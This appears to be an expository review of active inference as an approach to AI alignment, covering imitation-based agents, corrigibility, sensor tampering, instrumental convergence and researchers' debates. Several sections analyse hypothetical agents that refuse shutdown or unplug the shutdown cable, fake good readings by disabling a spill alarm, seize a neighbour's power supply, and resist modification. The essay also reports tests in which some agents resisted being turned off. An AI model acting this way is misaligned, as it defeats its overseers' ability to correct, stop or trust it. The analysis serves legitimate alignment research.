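Jeff Beck proposed a different approach in the comments on Byrnes's post about the free-energy principle (*All of Jeff Beck's Comments + Replies*). Beck worries that an agent told to maximize a reward for ending world hunger might do it by killing everyone. He would instead record how people act in some area and what results they get, then train an agent to reproduce this joint distribution of actions and outcomes. The training would use Millidge and colleagues' proposed divergence between the predicted and the desired future. The designer would then train a second agent to produce better outcomes with the same distribution of actions. Because its actions would stay typical of people, the second agent should do nothing drastic.

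Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with sore wrists, and 100 of them have a fracture. The doctors X-ray 300 patients and find 70 of the fractures. The second agent must also X-ray 300, but it might find 90 fractures by choosing the patients better. X-raying everybody would find all 100, but it would change the distribution of actions.

The constraint covers only what the designer records, so an agent could order 300 X-rays and never X-ray an elderly patient. Recording the doctors' decisions for each kind of patient would prevent this, but if the records were detailed enough, the agent would have to copy the doctors exactly and could not improve on them.

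The KL divergence can also be small when an agent takes a rare action much more often than people do. Suppose people take some drastic action once in a million decisions, and the agent takes it once in a hundred. The divergence is 0.08, the same as when people choose evenly between two harmless options and the agent chooses one of them 70% of the time. A limit on the divergence that allows the harmless change would therefore also allow the drastic one.

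Byrnes replied that most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and that it is hard to tell from a recording whether a person moved deliberately. He added that the outcomes people most want from advanced AI, such as new inventions, have never happened, so no record includes them. Beck acknowledges that some outcomes may be out of reach and suggests shifting the target in small steps, retraining the agent each time. No one has tested the proposal. The most similar existing method is the KL penalty that developers use when they train language models by reward.

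### Traffic law as a context for preferences

In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulated an agent that has to follow the law. They borrow from the economic analysis of law, which treats people as choosing what they prefer within legal limits. They prefer to treat a law as changing the context in which people choose, rather than what people want or what they think will happen. On this view, people have different preferences in different contexts, as when someone consistently prefers ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter.

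In one example, an agent drives a car in the left lane. It may normally cross to the right lane only where the centre line is dashed, but it must move over for an emergency vehicle even where the line is solid. Crossing a solid line makes other drivers honk. The agent mildly prefers to reach the right lane in normal conditions and strongly prefers it in an emergency. It always dislikes honking.

The agent has to infer whether there is an emergency, and it starts by giving one a probability of 0.125. It hears a siren 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, one siren raises the probability to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.875.

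Constant and colleagues ran the simulation under seven conditions, with ten decisions in each. With a full line and no siren, the car drove up to the decision point and stayed in its lane. With a full line and a siren, it crossed despite the honking. It crossed a dashed line with or without a siren. When the line changed from full to dashed partway through, the car waited for the change unless it heard a siren. Its precision, or confidence, stayed low while the situation was unclear and rose when a siren made it clear. Constant and colleagues suggest showing this confidence to other drivers with a coloured light on the roof.

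The simulation works as intended, but the researchers chose the preferences that produce the behaviour, and they did not compare the car with a reward learner. A context-dependent reward would rank the outcomes the same way. The car also stays behind a full line only to avoid being honked at, so with the same preferences and nobody around to honk, it would cross. Constant and colleagues describe the model as a custom module for one kind of situation and acknowledge that it does not learn. They suggest that later versions could learn local customs from how often people do things, such as whether pedestrians wait at a red light on an empty street. A car that learned this way would also learn to speed if it observed other drivers speeding.

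### Whether avoiding surprise makes an agent accept correction

A corrigible agent lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down. Wen claims that the drive to minimize surprise promotes corrigibility. A correction is evidence that one of the agent's predictions was wrong, so an agent that wants accurate predictions should take it into account. But an agent can also reduce surprise by preventing the correction.

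Suppose an agent's preference assigns a probability of 0.99 to the agent still running tomorrow, and its operators might send a shutdown order over a network cable. The table shows the score of each option, first with this preference alone and then with an added preference that assigns a probability of 0.9999 to carrying out any shutdown order the agent receives. Lower scores are better.

| What the agent does | Prefers to keep running | Also prefers to carry out shutdown orders |
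|---|---|---|
| Shuts down when told to | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Refuses the order | 0.01 | 9.22 |
| Unplugs the cable before an order arrives | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The agent that only expects to keep running refuses to shut down. The second preference stops it from refusing, but not from unplugging the cable, so the designer needs another preference to protect the cable. None of these preferences follows from minimizing surprise. A designer could make the agent indifferent to whether it is running, but it might still resist because it can't finish its other tasks after a shutdown. Da Costa and colleagues expect their robot to protect itself for a similar reason.

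The best argument for Wen's claim relies on epistemic value. An agent that is unsure what people want should welcome their corrections because they are informative. But this motive weakens as the agent learns. Once it is 99% sure which of two things its users want, it expects to gain at most 0.06 nats of information by asking them, while a shutdown carries a penalty of 4.61 nats.

Wen's paper also predicts that agents built on this framework will develop self-preservation. It recommends that researchers watch for "survival strategies developed by obsolete agents facing phase-out". Wen expects the danger to stay limited because agents would have to state their goals in plain language. The paper also proposes measuring how well agents respond to feedback in the middle of a task.

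*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes adversarial tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which some current agents resisted being turned off. However, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that much more evidence is needed to show that shutting down AI will be catastrophically difficult.

Work on reward-based agents has gone further on corrigibility. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) presents a method for converting almost any goal into a corrigible version. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could prevent updates to its goals without losing any reward, and it maximises that prediction one step at a time. Since the prediction assumes that no update will happen, the agent gains nothing by preventing one. The method produced corrigible behaviour in grid worlds, and in language models when Hudson put it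 in their prompts.

### Writing the preferences down

Most of these proposals require someone to write a preference distribution, which is about as hard as writing a reward function. With 20 yes-or-no observations, a complete distribution needs a probability for each of 1,048,576 combinations. A designer can treat the observations as independent and write only 20 numbers, but then a spill counts as equally bad whether the room is full or empty. Someone writing a reward function faces the same trade-off.

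A preference distribution may have one advantage over a reward function. A reward function usually gives zero reward to any outcome it doesn't mention, which makes that outcome neutral. A distribution has to give every outcome some probability, so a designer can give a tiny one to every outcome they haven't listed. The agent will then avoid unfamiliar outcomes. This protects against hazards that nobody foresaw, but it also rules out most inventions. The designer of a reward function could get the same effect with a large penalty for anything unlisted. Epistemic value works against this caution, because unfamiliar situations often teach an agent the most.

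### Tampering with the sensors

In standard active inference, an agent's preferences are about its observations, which it can change without changing the world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem with an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes. Ring and Orseau analysed four idealized agents that plan perfectly and expect three of them to use the box. A reward learner programs the box to show the maximum reward. If it normally earns half the maximum, it does this once it is at least two-thirds sure that the box exists. A goal-seeking agent makes the box show that it has reached its goal, and an agent that wants to predict its input makes it show something easy to predict.

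The fourth agent seeks only knowledge. It has no lasting use for the box because it learns nothing from input it wrote itself. An active inference agent mixes these types because its pragmatic value resembles goal-seeking and its epistemic value resembles knowledge-seeking. Its behaviour depends on which value is larger.

Suppose a laboratory robot prefers its spill alarm to be silent. It can clean up a spill, which works 90% of the time, or unplug the alarm, which always silences it. It chooses the option with the lower score. If it cleans, it learns from the alarm whether the cleaning worked, and this information is worth 0.33, which is included in cleaning's score. With a preference of 0.99 for silence, cleaning scores 0.14 and unplugging 0.01, so the robot unplugs the alarm. With a preference of 0.9, cleaning scores 0 and unplugging 0.11, so it cleans. It switches at a preference of about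 0.96. An agent that strongly wants good readings is therefore the most likely to fake them, and designers would want strong preferences for good readings where the hazards are most dangerous.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard's reply to Ring and Orseau, recommends defining the agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its input. This remedy works for both rewards and preferences, and in active inference it means putting the preference on hidden states. A robot with a preference of 0.99 for there actually being no spill would score 4.61 for unplugging the alarm and leaving the spill, and 0.14 for cleaning, where lower is better. Hibbard notes that the agent then needs an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. An agent might also corrupt its own model, for example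 by avoiding evidence of a spill, if its planning ignores that this would make its beliefs wrong.

Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case where a change would take away the agent's control of the box, the agent that seeks predictable input tries to prevent the change, much as an agent whose only goal is to survive would. This is a counterexample to the idea that wanting predictable input makes an agent accept modification.

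### Avoiding surprise by gaining control

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Some alignment writers equate this convergence with minimizing expected free energy. An agent that plans far ahead can lower its expected free energy by learning more about the world, staying able to act and making its surroundings more predictable. Kiefer gives the example of a language model that learns to seize resources so that it receives only text it can easily predict, and jokes that "in polite circles" people call this active inference.

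*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) goes through the standard list of such goals and finds that active inference can describe all of them. It attributes self-preservation to a mixture of curiosity and empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions control what it later observes. But the usual formula doesn't include empowerment, and being able to describe a behaviour is weak evidence that an agent will show it. The simulated forager sought predictability in a small way when it settled beside one food source partly because its signals were less noisy there. It could only move to a less noisy place, but a more capable agent could reduce the noise in its surroundings.

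*Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the step from a useful intermediate goal to a dangerous agent needs further assumptions. Self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. For example, the factory agent may also prefer good relations with its neighbours. Suppose its preference gives a probability of 0.01 to a conflict with them, and seizing their power supply causes one. With standard expected free energy and a preference of 0.99 for meeting the quota, the seizure raises expected free energy by about 4.6 once and lowers it by 0.045 a day, so it reduces the total after about 101 days. An agent that plans a year ahead therefore seizes the power supply, while one that plans a week ahead does not. A reward learner with the same penalties and planning horizon would make the same choices.

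## Reception among alignment and machine-learning researchers

Active inference has a few committed advocates among alignment researchers and several well-informed critics. The two sides have argued mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much alignment work first appears. Roman Leventov wrote *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* (2022) to make the theory better known, because he found that people there seldom mentioned it.

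### Early puzzlement

One early introduction for these readers was *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He quoted a researcher at Columbia University who had spent an hour and a half on one of Friston's papers with 15 brain-imaging specialists, none of whom could make sense of it. Alexander found that writers used "free energy" for at least four things: a term in an approximation to Bayes' rule, the general aim of approximating it well, a supposed basic human drive to reduce uncertainty, and a description of how living things stay alive. He also quoted a philosopher who argued in a blog that perception and action minimize different quantities, though the two problems look alike mathematically.

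In the comments on the post, a reader called jamii described questioning Friston after a guest lecture and then spending days trying to apply his papers to a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. Jamii found few worked examples, inconsistent notation, and different models in different papers. Jamii leaned towards thinking that "the emperor has no clothes" but offered to look again if someone published working code for a standard problem. A year later, Sajid and colleagues' comparison on the frozen lake came close to meeting that request.

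Eli Sennesh, a doctoral student who knew the mathematics, defended the theory. He agreed that the free-energy principle was not a single model and compared it to "supervised learning", a term that covers thousands of different networks. He thought its main attraction was that it measures the value of exploring and the value of reaching a goal in the same units. He also said that when he presented the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, everyone there was as confused as Alexander.

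The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two procedures that people describe as minimizing prediction error. In the first, an agent mixes its preferences into its beliefs and then does whatever it believes it will do. Christiano considered this equivalent to having separate beliefs and desires, so he saw the choice between the two designs as an implementation detail. In the second, an agent plans ahead to make its future prediction errors small, which he thought implausible as an account of people. He warned that evidence for the first procedure is not evidence for the second. The warning still applies, because experiments showing that the brain predicts its input provide little evidence about how it chooses.

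### The thermostat quiz

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain in order to make brain-like AI safe, published the most detailed criticism in early 2023. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he agrees with active inference theorists that the cortex predicts its input, learns from its errors, interprets sensory data in a roughly Bayesian way and includes the person's own actions in its model. He objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. Since the principle applies equally to bacteria, he doubts that it is a useful first step towards explaining human curiosity or borderline personality disorder.

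His thermostat quiz tests whether the theory helps anyone reason about a simple machine. If two thermostats, set to 18 °C and 21 °C, control one heater, the room stays near 18 °C when both must be on for the heater to run, and near 21 °C when either is enough. A sticky thermostat set to 20 °C might switch on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, so the temperature swings between the two. If the heater can start only once an hour, a draughty room will get colder than the setting before the heater starts again.

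Anyone who wanted to say which temperature such a system "predicts" would first have to work through its wiring. Byrnes bets that even the researchers who have written active inference models of such systems would answer the quiz in the ordinary way. He once designed an unusually complicated control system, and none of the engineers he worked with ever mentioned active inference.

Leventov answered within days, in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He argued that control theory works best for machines that people design and is an incomplete guide to brains and neural networks, which people grow or train. Pressed in the comments about an actual thermostat, he agreed that calling it an active inference system would be unhelpful, but denied that it would be incorrect. Byrnes then asked for an example of anything that keeps itself intact and is not an active inference agent.

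The problem with Leventov's answer is that if a metal coil and a heater count as an active inference agent, an alignment researcher learns almost nothing from hearing that a system is one. A narrower definition would exclude the thermostat, which has no plans to score and no beliefs to revise. But under that definition, the free-energy principle alone couldn't show that an animal or an AI system is an active inference agent. Researchers would also have to examine how it works.

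### The lizard and its algorithm

The same issue arises for learned behaviour in the example of a lizard that moves between warm and cool places. Byrnes asked readers to suppose that its brain ran a reinforcement learning algorithm. Leventov replied that imposing such an algorithm on a lizard was no more justified than imposing active inference, and that scientists should find out which one better predicts its behaviour. Byrnes answered that he was imposing nothing, since the algorithm was part of the example, and Leventov conceded that he had missed this. In June 2026 Byrnes rewrote the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. In the new version, the lizard's brain literally runs PPO, the standard algorithm that Metoyer used in the grid world, and its reward falls with the square of the difference between its body temperature and a set point.

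By the exponential rule, that reward is the same as a bell-shaped preference, so both theories can represent this lizard's goal equally well, but their mechanisms differ. PPO gradually adjusts a rule for choosing actions. If the lizard has learned to run left when it is hot, and a rockfall moves the shade to the right, it will keep running left until enough bad outcomes have changed the rule. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings could turn right as soon as it knew where the shade was.

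Byrnes is right that knowing the algorithm is more informative than redescribing the goal, but as Leventov points out, nobody knows a real lizard's algorithm in advance. Leventov thinks the more abstract description is still useful for alignment, because researchers don't know what kind of system the first very capable AI will be, and a concept such as reward may not carry over from one design to another.

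### One equation, two learning problems

Byrnes's strongest argument is that one learning algorithm cannot cover both changing a prediction and changing the world to match it, though he accepts that one equation can.

Byrnes thinks that the brain handles predicting and acting in different places, with the predictive model centred on the cortex and the learning of values centred on the striatum. In machine-learning terms, predicting is supervised learning, in which every attempt comes with the correct answer. Someone who expects a falling ball to bounce and sees it land flat immediately learns what they should have predicted. Acting is reinforcement learning, in which the learner finds out only how well its own choice worked. Someone who jumps left to catch a ball and misses learns that the jump failed, but not whether they should have jumped right or stood still.

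In reply, Leventov pointed out that perception exists to guide action, and that the two are coupled in one body. He compared them to a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Engineers study each network separately, but they also need to understand how the pair behaves together. This is a fair reason to study the whole system, but it does not answer Byrnes's point that the two parts learn from different information.

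The discrete-time version of active inference has a better answer to the problem that Byrnes describes, because it calculates actions from a model instead of learning them. It learns the model by counting, and each observation determines exactly what to add to the counts, so it needs only supervised learning. However, it must compare a great many plans. When there are too many, researchers train a neural network to choose actions, and the problem returns. The agent by Akgül and colleagues, for instance, learns its actions from reward.

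Leventov and Byrnes also disagreed about the experiment in which neurons played Pong. Leventov argued that its result was hard to understand without active inference, but a reader of his reply answered that the theory made it more confusing. Byrnes doubted that the cells had learned the game and suspected selective analysis, though he accepted a commenter's point that the published critique he had cited dealt only with the paper's wording. He also suspected that, even if the learning was real, the cells were responding to the waveform, since by his account the random stimulation was 150 millivolts at 5 hertz and the regular stimulation was 75 millivolts at 100 hertz.

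### A better definition of an agent

Jeff Beck, who later proposed training agents to copy people's actions and outcomes, conceded that the principle adds little for an engineer who wants better agents, but defended it as a way to say precisely what an agent is. Reinforcement learning defines an agent by what it can sense and do, how it forms beliefs, and what reward it maximizes. If that definition predicts the wrong behaviour, the beliefs or the reward may be at fault, and an observer can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Beck would instead define an agent by the joint probabilities of its observations and actions, which an observer can measure.

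Beck's definition removes the ambiguity by leaving out the question that caused it. It counts a forager that digs in the valley because it expects rain and one that digs there because it values wet-weather meals more as the same agent, as long as their records match. Alignment researchers worry most about situations not yet in the record, where the two could act differently, so they need to know which forager they have.

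Byrnes replied that definitions and algorithms are different topics. Someone who understands a robot's algorithm can work out what it will do without settling whether it has beliefs. He said he would be interested in a definition that counted him as an agent and excluded rocks and flames, but he would first try to restate it without free energy.

Leventov makes a broader version of Beck's case. He thinks active inference clarifies concepts that confuse alignment researchers, because it treats goals as beliefs about the future. He also argues that it is more general than reinforcement learning, since it reduces to reinforcement learning under certain limits and not the other way round. But he finds the usual derivation of expected free energy from the free-energy principle unconvincing, and he prefers to treat active inference as only inspired by the principle. He also calls the current theory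 "doomed" as a general account of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent probability distribution. He thinks most minds can't, because their answers depend on the context in which a question comes up. He compares the theory to Newtonian mechanics, which is wrong in general but still useful.

### Kulveit's reasons and reservations

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, has done the most to apply active inference to language models. He and Rose Hadshar wrote *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023) in response to "Simulators", an influential essay that treats language models as systems that simulate the characters in a text. The essay's author commented on the Alignment Forum that they had not known about active inference when they wrote "Simulators" and had since merged the two views.

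Kulveit explained why he prefers active inference in a podcast interview, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, with the alignment researcher Daniel Filan. He thinks researchers would have a better chance of aligning AI if they had something like a physics of intelligent systems, and that the alignment community keeps reinventing ideas already found in active inference. He also finds it easier to think about pretraining this way, because a model that only predicts text receives no reward. But he described his preference as perhaps "personal aesthetic preference", and said one could read the equations of active inference as reinforcement learning with extra terms for information. Leventov treats reinforcement learning as part of active inference, while Kulveit allows the reverse, and which theory contains the other depends mostly on how broadly one defines reward.

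He called the style of many original papers "sort of horrible". He suspects that trying to explain everything with the free-energy principle is too ambitious, and compares the state of the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists did not yet know which formulations were equivalent.

Filan asked why someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup does not satisfy the prediction by looking at a photograph of their hand holding it. Kulveit answered that seeing and acting differ at the edge of the body, where muscles can contract to remove a mismatch but light receptors cannot. He added that a still photograph would clash with everything else the brain predicts. Better illusions do work. People who watch a rubber hand being stroked in time with their own hidden hand start to react as if the rubber hand were theirs. Kulveit's answer means that only the quality of the agent's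 model protects it from fooling itself, as with the robot that could unplug its spill alarm.

Kulveit offers what he calls a guess about where preferences come from. Before large brains existed, evolution had already built chemical systems to control temperature, food and so on. It then connected a general-purpose predictor to them and fixed the predictor's expectations about a few bodily variables. Over a lifetime the predictor learns, for example, that its owner wears a jacket in cold weather, and this expectation comes to work as a goal. Byrnes also believes that old control circuits are joined to a predictive cortex, but he would explain the jacket goal by reinforcement learning rather than prediction.

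### Goals that compete

Richard Ngo, who had recently left OpenAI to work independently, took a more favourable view in 2025. He named expected utility maximization and active inference as the two best candidates for a theory of intelligent agency. He likes that active inference builds beliefs and goals from the same concepts, so that both change when the concepts do. But he thinks it lacks any account of goals that act strategically against each other inside one agent.

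In the simplest versions of active inference, an agent settles a conflict between its parts by averaging their predictions, giving more weight to the more confident part. If one part of a person wants to go to bed at ten, another wants midnight, and both are equally confident, the person goes to bed at eleven. If the second part claims three times as much confidence as the first, bedtime moves to half past eleven, so each part gains by exaggerating its confidence. Ngo proposes borrowing methods that discourage this. The parts would bet against each other in a prediction market about what will happen, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on values.

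Ngo says that his understanding of active inference is incomplete and that he is confused about how expected free energy works. His criticism still applies to the standard model, in which preferences are fixed numbers that an agent adds together. His evidence for the separate claim that a person's goals behave like rival bargainers is mostly an analogy with how people experience inner conflict.

Active inference researchers have worked on related problems. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) combines the theory with game theory to model separate agents with competing objectives. *As One and Many* (2024) deals with the conditions under which a group of active inference agents forms a larger agent. Neither paper addresses quite the problem Ngo raises, conflict among the goals of a single agent.

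### What the posts can show

These exchanges are good evidence of the arguments and of what each side will concede under questioning, but poor evidence of what most researchers think. Researchers who tried the theory and quietly dropped it, or who never heard of it, don't write posts about it, so counting posts overstates both enthusiasm and hostility. Byrnes writes that reinforcement learning practitioners almost universally find the active inference perspective unhelpful, but this is his impression, not a survey. He lists five books as his main sources on the theory, along with some papers and blog posts. Leventov wrote during the debate that his understanding had changed considerably within a few weeks.

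The same few people appear on several sides of the debate. Byrnes thanks Sennesh and Beren Millidge for trying to explain the theory to him, and Leventov co-wrote the main paper on language models with Kulveit. Researchers' choices about what to build are better evidence of a field's opinion than comments from a dozen of them.

### Millidge's verdict

Millidge's assessment is the most informative because he worked on active inference before judging it. He began his doctorate hoping that it would fix shortcomings in reinforcement learning. Active inference agents could then solve only small grid worlds, and he set out to scale them up. He describes the outcome in *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024).

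The early active inference agents were limited because they stored the world as tables of probabilities. Millidge replaced the tables with deep neural networks, and the agents then did about as well as deep reinforcement learning. He concluded that how well an agent scales depends on the form of its model and has little to do with the choice between the two theories. This led to his proofs of how closely the theories are related, and to his work on why expected free energy favours exploration. He eventually saw no "secret sauce" in active inference that would improve performance on practical tasks, since an engineer who wants exploration can add a bonus for it.

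He also came to think the theory's support from neuroscience "quite weak", and now prefers to study the brain's algorithms directly and look for a Bayesian interpretation afterwards. He sees more promise in the theory for alignment. In his view, many feared failures come from an AI system being too sure of its goal, and Bayesian methods are a natural way to represent uncertainty about goals and to limit how hard a system optimizes. The KL penalty in language-model training already limits optimization to some extent, though its developers arrived at it without active inference.

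Millidge says he knows the literature best up to 2020 and 2021, so his verdict does not cover everything published since. He continued to work on active inference after his critical papers, co-writing *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022) with 19 others. The paper sets out a programme for building networks of active inference agents and comes from VERSES, a company that has invested heavily in the approach.

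### Adoption in machine learning

Machine learning shares many ideas with active inference, but most of them came from elsewhere. Control as inference, for example, has its own history within reinforcement learning. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024), which defends the theory, acknowledges that reinforcement learning practitioners have used curiosity rewards and similar devices from the beginning. It argues that these were added as rules of thumb, whereas active inference derives exploration from assumptions about living things. This advantage is weakened because the derivations need extra assumptions of their own. *Deconstructing deep active inference* reports that researchers have not settled how to calculate epistemic value when neural networks replace the tables.

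Researchers on both sides also accept the idea of learning a model of the world by prediction. Byrnes notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, endorses it without being committed to the free-energy principle. The Dreamer agents developed by Danijar Hafner, who also co-wrote the paper on sophisticated inference with Friston, may come closest to combining the two accounts. A Dreamer agent learns its world model by reducing a quantity closely related to variational free energy, an approach to perception that would suit an active inference theorist. It then practises inside that model to earn as much ordinary reward as possible.

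Research under the name active inference remains a small field. The International Workshop on Active Inference has run since 2020, and the fourth was held in Ghent in September 2023. VERSES researchers have built working systems, including AXIOM, and several of these researchers worked with Friston on the agent that learned the paddle game. Researchers were still producing new derivations, benchmarks and agents in 2026.

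In published work, the leading laboratories describe main models such as Claude and o3 in terms of text prediction, imitation and reward, not active inference. Developers write down goals as constitutions and graders rather than preference distributions. This is evidence about what has worked at scale, which is a separate question from how animals come to want things. Millidge explains the laboratories' approach by saying that one simple method, training a large neural network through small corrections to its weights, has so far outperformed more refined Bayesian methods. He thinks some of those methods may eventually scale, and he values active inference partly because its researchers keep working on them.
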